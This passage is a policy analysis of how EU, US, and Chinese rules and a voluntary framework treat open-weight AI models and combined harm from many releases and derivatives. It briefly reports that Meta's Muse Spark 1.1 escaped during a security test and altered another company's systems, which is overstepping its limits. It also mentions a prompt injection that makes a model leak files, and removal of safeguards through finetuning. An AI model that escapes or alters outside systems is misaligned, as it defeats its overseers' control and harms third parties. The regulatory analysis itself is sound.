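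For assessing risk, the Code defines "model" to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A developer therefore can't test only its safest version. It also has to consider whether its safeguards would still work after retraining. The Code lists the number of users and interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. This assessment is broader than a test of one file, but it still covers only one provider's model and leaves out what rivals' models add to the same harm.

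As a baseline, each company defines its own measurable levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explains which levels it considers acceptable. A rival's release doesn't change those levels, though the company can revise them. The company may release a model only if each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable with a margin of safety.

If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, its developer can skip outside evaluation and a public summary of the assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it can't simply name a competitor's closed product as the reference.

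This avoids repeating expensive work on nearly the same model. But the Code lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk, and it doesn't clearly prevent each new model from becoming the reference for the next. Minor gains could then add up, at least until a model reached one of the company's fixed levels. The comparison also mainly covers what a model can do, so ten models equal to the reference could all qualify, even if each brought in new users.

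The Code exempts a developer from its security measures against theft for any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. That is reasonable, since a thief could download the better model for free. But each time someone publishes a more capable open model, more of the closed models qualify for the exemption. The exemption doesn't cover models that equal the best open one, and it doesn't excuse a developer from assessing the risks of publishing its own weights.

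### Monitoring after release

The Code also requires developers to monitor their models once they are on the market. Some methods it suggests work even for downloaded weights, such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. Özcan and colleagues observe that, because such monitoring is difficult, the Code places more emphasis on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to people who build on a model.

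A developer may have to update its own assessment after a serious incident with a similar model, which is useful when models share flaws. If a hidden instruction in an email made one company's model leak files, other companies would have a reason to check their own models before an attacker tried the same thing on them.

The duty to monitor lasts until the developer retires the model from the market. People usually stop using a closed model at that point, but copies of an open model keep running. A developer might take down its official download page and argue that its duty had ended, while a regulator might reply that the model was still available on other sites. If the risk later proves unacceptable, the Code's options include withdrawing or recalling the model, but for an open model this would remove only the official copy.

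Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so many open models now in use have not yet reached their deadline.

### Modifications too small to count

Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Tse and colleagues. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a rule of thumb that a change is large enough if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

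Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the rule of thumb, someone who finetunes it would count as a provider only if they used more than 10^25 operations. If ten thousand people each made a finetune with 3 × 10^21 operations, together they would use as much computing as the original developer did, but none of them would count as a provider.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is also a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Some developers try to make a finished model forget hazardous knowledge, and Tse and colleagues cite research that defeated the best such methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Someone who does this may greatly change the model's risk with very little computing. The general test could arguably cover that person, but the rule of thumb would not. Regulators would also have to find whoever made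 the change, and many uploaders use only an account name.

The duties are lighter still for models without systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Code's documentation requirements don't apply to such models if they are free and open-source. Most of the compressed copies, adapters and hobbyists' finetunes on Hugging Face, including image adapters trained to depict real women, therefore probably fall outside all the Act's duties for model providers. The Code names intimate images made without consent as an example of a risk to consider, but the models used to make them are usually too small to come under the Code.

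Other laws still apply to the makers of derivatives, including criminal law on abuse imagery. The developer of a large base model must account for likely modifications in its assessment. But the developer does most of this assessment before release, when nobody knows how many derivatives there will be. The Act gives no one a clear duty to count them later or to assess the combined effects of thousands of exempt modifications.

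### American state laws

In the United States, state laws set the most detailed duties for developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers both open and closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

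California's law sets an unusually firm baseline for judging catastrophic risk. A developer can leave out information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model, but it can't leave out information merely because a rival's model provides it. This is close to comparing the model with a world without modern AI, so earlier releases of similar models don't make the next one look harmless.

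However, the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies have adopted similar thresholds. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under California's law and the EU's code, sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident.

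A limit of this kind suits attacks and disasters but leaves out diffuse harm, however large the total. If criminals used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 businesses in separate frauds, the losses would add up to $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the limit.

### The federal review and the argument over open weights

The Trump administration has set up a voluntary safety review for the most capable models. Little is known about it, but MacCarthy wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (August 2026) that it "apparently excludes open weight models". If so, a developer can avoid the review by releasing a model's weights openly, even though that release can't be reversed.

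MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. The campaigners feared that officials would restrict Chinese open models to retaliate against developers who had allegedly trained them on the output of American models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but doesn't think this justifies exempting them from review. One of his examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently be exempt.

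Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes get round the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but the provider of a closed model can respond by changing its filters or closing an account. A better answer is to test the open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This test would show what the release makes possible, whether or not the safeguards last.

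He also thinks the government could restrict a model that failed, because most people rely on hosting sites and cloud companies within reach of American law. A ban would make the model less attractive to ordinary users, even if determined criminals kept a copy. The main gap would be foreign companies and servers, and he recommends cooperating with China to address it. His proposal would still judge each model separately, so it could stop an especially dangerous release but not a build-up of individually acceptable ones.

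### Export controls

Export controls have had more effect on closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

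Lawfare points out that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Z.ai must have trained its model well before the order, so the controls didn't cause the release. But the release does show that foreign users who lose access to one model may have others, though GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models in British tests.

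Published weights are harder to control because there is no customer to refuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 Biden administration rule that covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Just Security argues that controls on open models would be porous and could reduce American influence, and that the form of release should instead match each model's risk. Khawam thinks export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right points in the supply chain.

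### Chinese guidance

China's binding rules have mostly dealt with services that companies offer to the public. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models but focus on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, also covers services. Someone who runs a copy of an open model at home is not offering a service, unlike a company that builds a chatbot on one.

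China's national guidance has paid more attention to open models. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing official concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, recognizes that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It grades risk by how capable the AI is and by the setting and scale of its use.

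Because the grading includes scale of use, two equally capable systems can receive different grades if one has far more users. The guidance also describes a form of aggregate harm, in which a fault in one robot could spread through a whole fleet. The same reasoning would apply to many deployments of one base model, but grading each application by its own scale would miss the combined scale of a hundred similar ones.

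According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China's state radio news site, companies are to assess themselves, third parties are to verify the results, and regulators are to make spot checks. An official at the country's internet regulator acknowledged that routine expert testing for back doors in open-source components still needed work. Tse and colleagues write that TC260's guidance asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, name prohibited uses, and tell users which security responsibilities come with a download.

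### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues addresses open-weight models more directly than any of these rules do. It is voluntary, and Z.AI, which helped write it, publishes open-weight models. It covers only general-purpose models whose dangerous capabilities are close to the frontier, so it would not apply to most derivatives or to small image models.

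The framework takes its limits from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. "Red lines" are outcomes that developers should treat as unacceptable, and "yellow lines" are early warnings. Developers judge how close a release is to these lines by weighing the retrained model's abilities, likely users and settings against society's defences.

The result puts the release in one of three zones:

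- In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions with their safeguards removed, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages, for example by starting with approved researchers.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and assesses the model again.

A model may also move into the red zone after its weights are public, perhaps because someone finds a better way to retrain it. The framework then relies on the hosting sites and other organisations around the model, but it doesn't specify what they must do or who would pay.

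The marginal-risk test compares a release with existing tools and closed models. If the release exceeds the closed frontier, the framework calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model on par with the frontier needs standard tests, and one well below it needs much less testing. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, tools or form of release.

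The framework's red lines stay fixed, but the amount of testing depends on how good the best closed models are at the time. As those models improve, an open model of a given ability would receive less testing, even though it could do as much damage as before. The framework partly corrects for this by asking developers to review periodically whether the build-up of capabilities calls for a different threshold. However, each developer would do its own review, and nobody would combine the results.

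The framework also notes that a bias or security weakness in a widely used base model can cause related failures in many applications, but it gives no method for counting the exposed deployments.

The framework from Tse and colleagues leaves out systemic risks and loss of control for lack of evidence that open release makes them worse, though they say they will add them if such evidence appears. This keeps the framework focused on what is different about open weights. But because it considers only the risk that open models add compared with closed ones, it would leave out a risk that grows with the number of models of both kinds, however large that risk became. The framework is also slightly inconsistent, since the red lines it adopts include loss of control, and many people would call the spread of a shared flaw a systemic risk.

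### Who could act on the total

The table compares these approaches.

| Approach | What it assesses | Baseline | Who watches the total | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | One provider's model, in all relevant versions | The provider's own risk levels, with some comparisons between models | No clear duty, but the Commission receives the reports | The Commission, against providers |
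| California's law | One developer's large models | Information available without AI models | A state office, for reported incidents only | The state attorney general |
| US federal review | Apparently one closed model at a time | Not public | Not public | The federal government, mainly through pressure |
| US export controls | Access to particular models | None | Nobody | The Commerce Department |
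| TC260 guidance | Models and applications | Grades based on setting, ability and scale | Government monitoring in general | Regulators, using other rules |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | One release and its likely modifications | Red lines, plus existing tools and closed models | Each developer, through periodic reviews | The developer before release, others afterwards |

California comes closest to publishing a total. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must issue a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. These summaries could show a pattern across several developers, but only for incidents that someone has noticed and traced to a large model.

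The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, is better placed to look ahead. It receives safety reports from every developer that follows the Code, so it could compare their assumptions about each other and consider the combined effect of several similar releases. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code warned that the Office's staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a separate foresight unit and supported a proposal for 200 staff to implement the Act. Such a unit could estimate total harm, though it would learn little about small derivatives from the developers' reports.

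Hosting sites know more about derivatives, because they hold models from many developers and can see which ones are spreading. Tse and colleagues regard these sites and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining point of control after release, for instance through identity checks on users. A site can remove a whole family of harmful variants at once, which no single developer can do. But it can't see private copies, and it has a commercial interest in hosting popular models. If regulators want hosts to monitor total harm, they will have to specify which figures hosts must report and who decides when a family has become too harmful to keep online.
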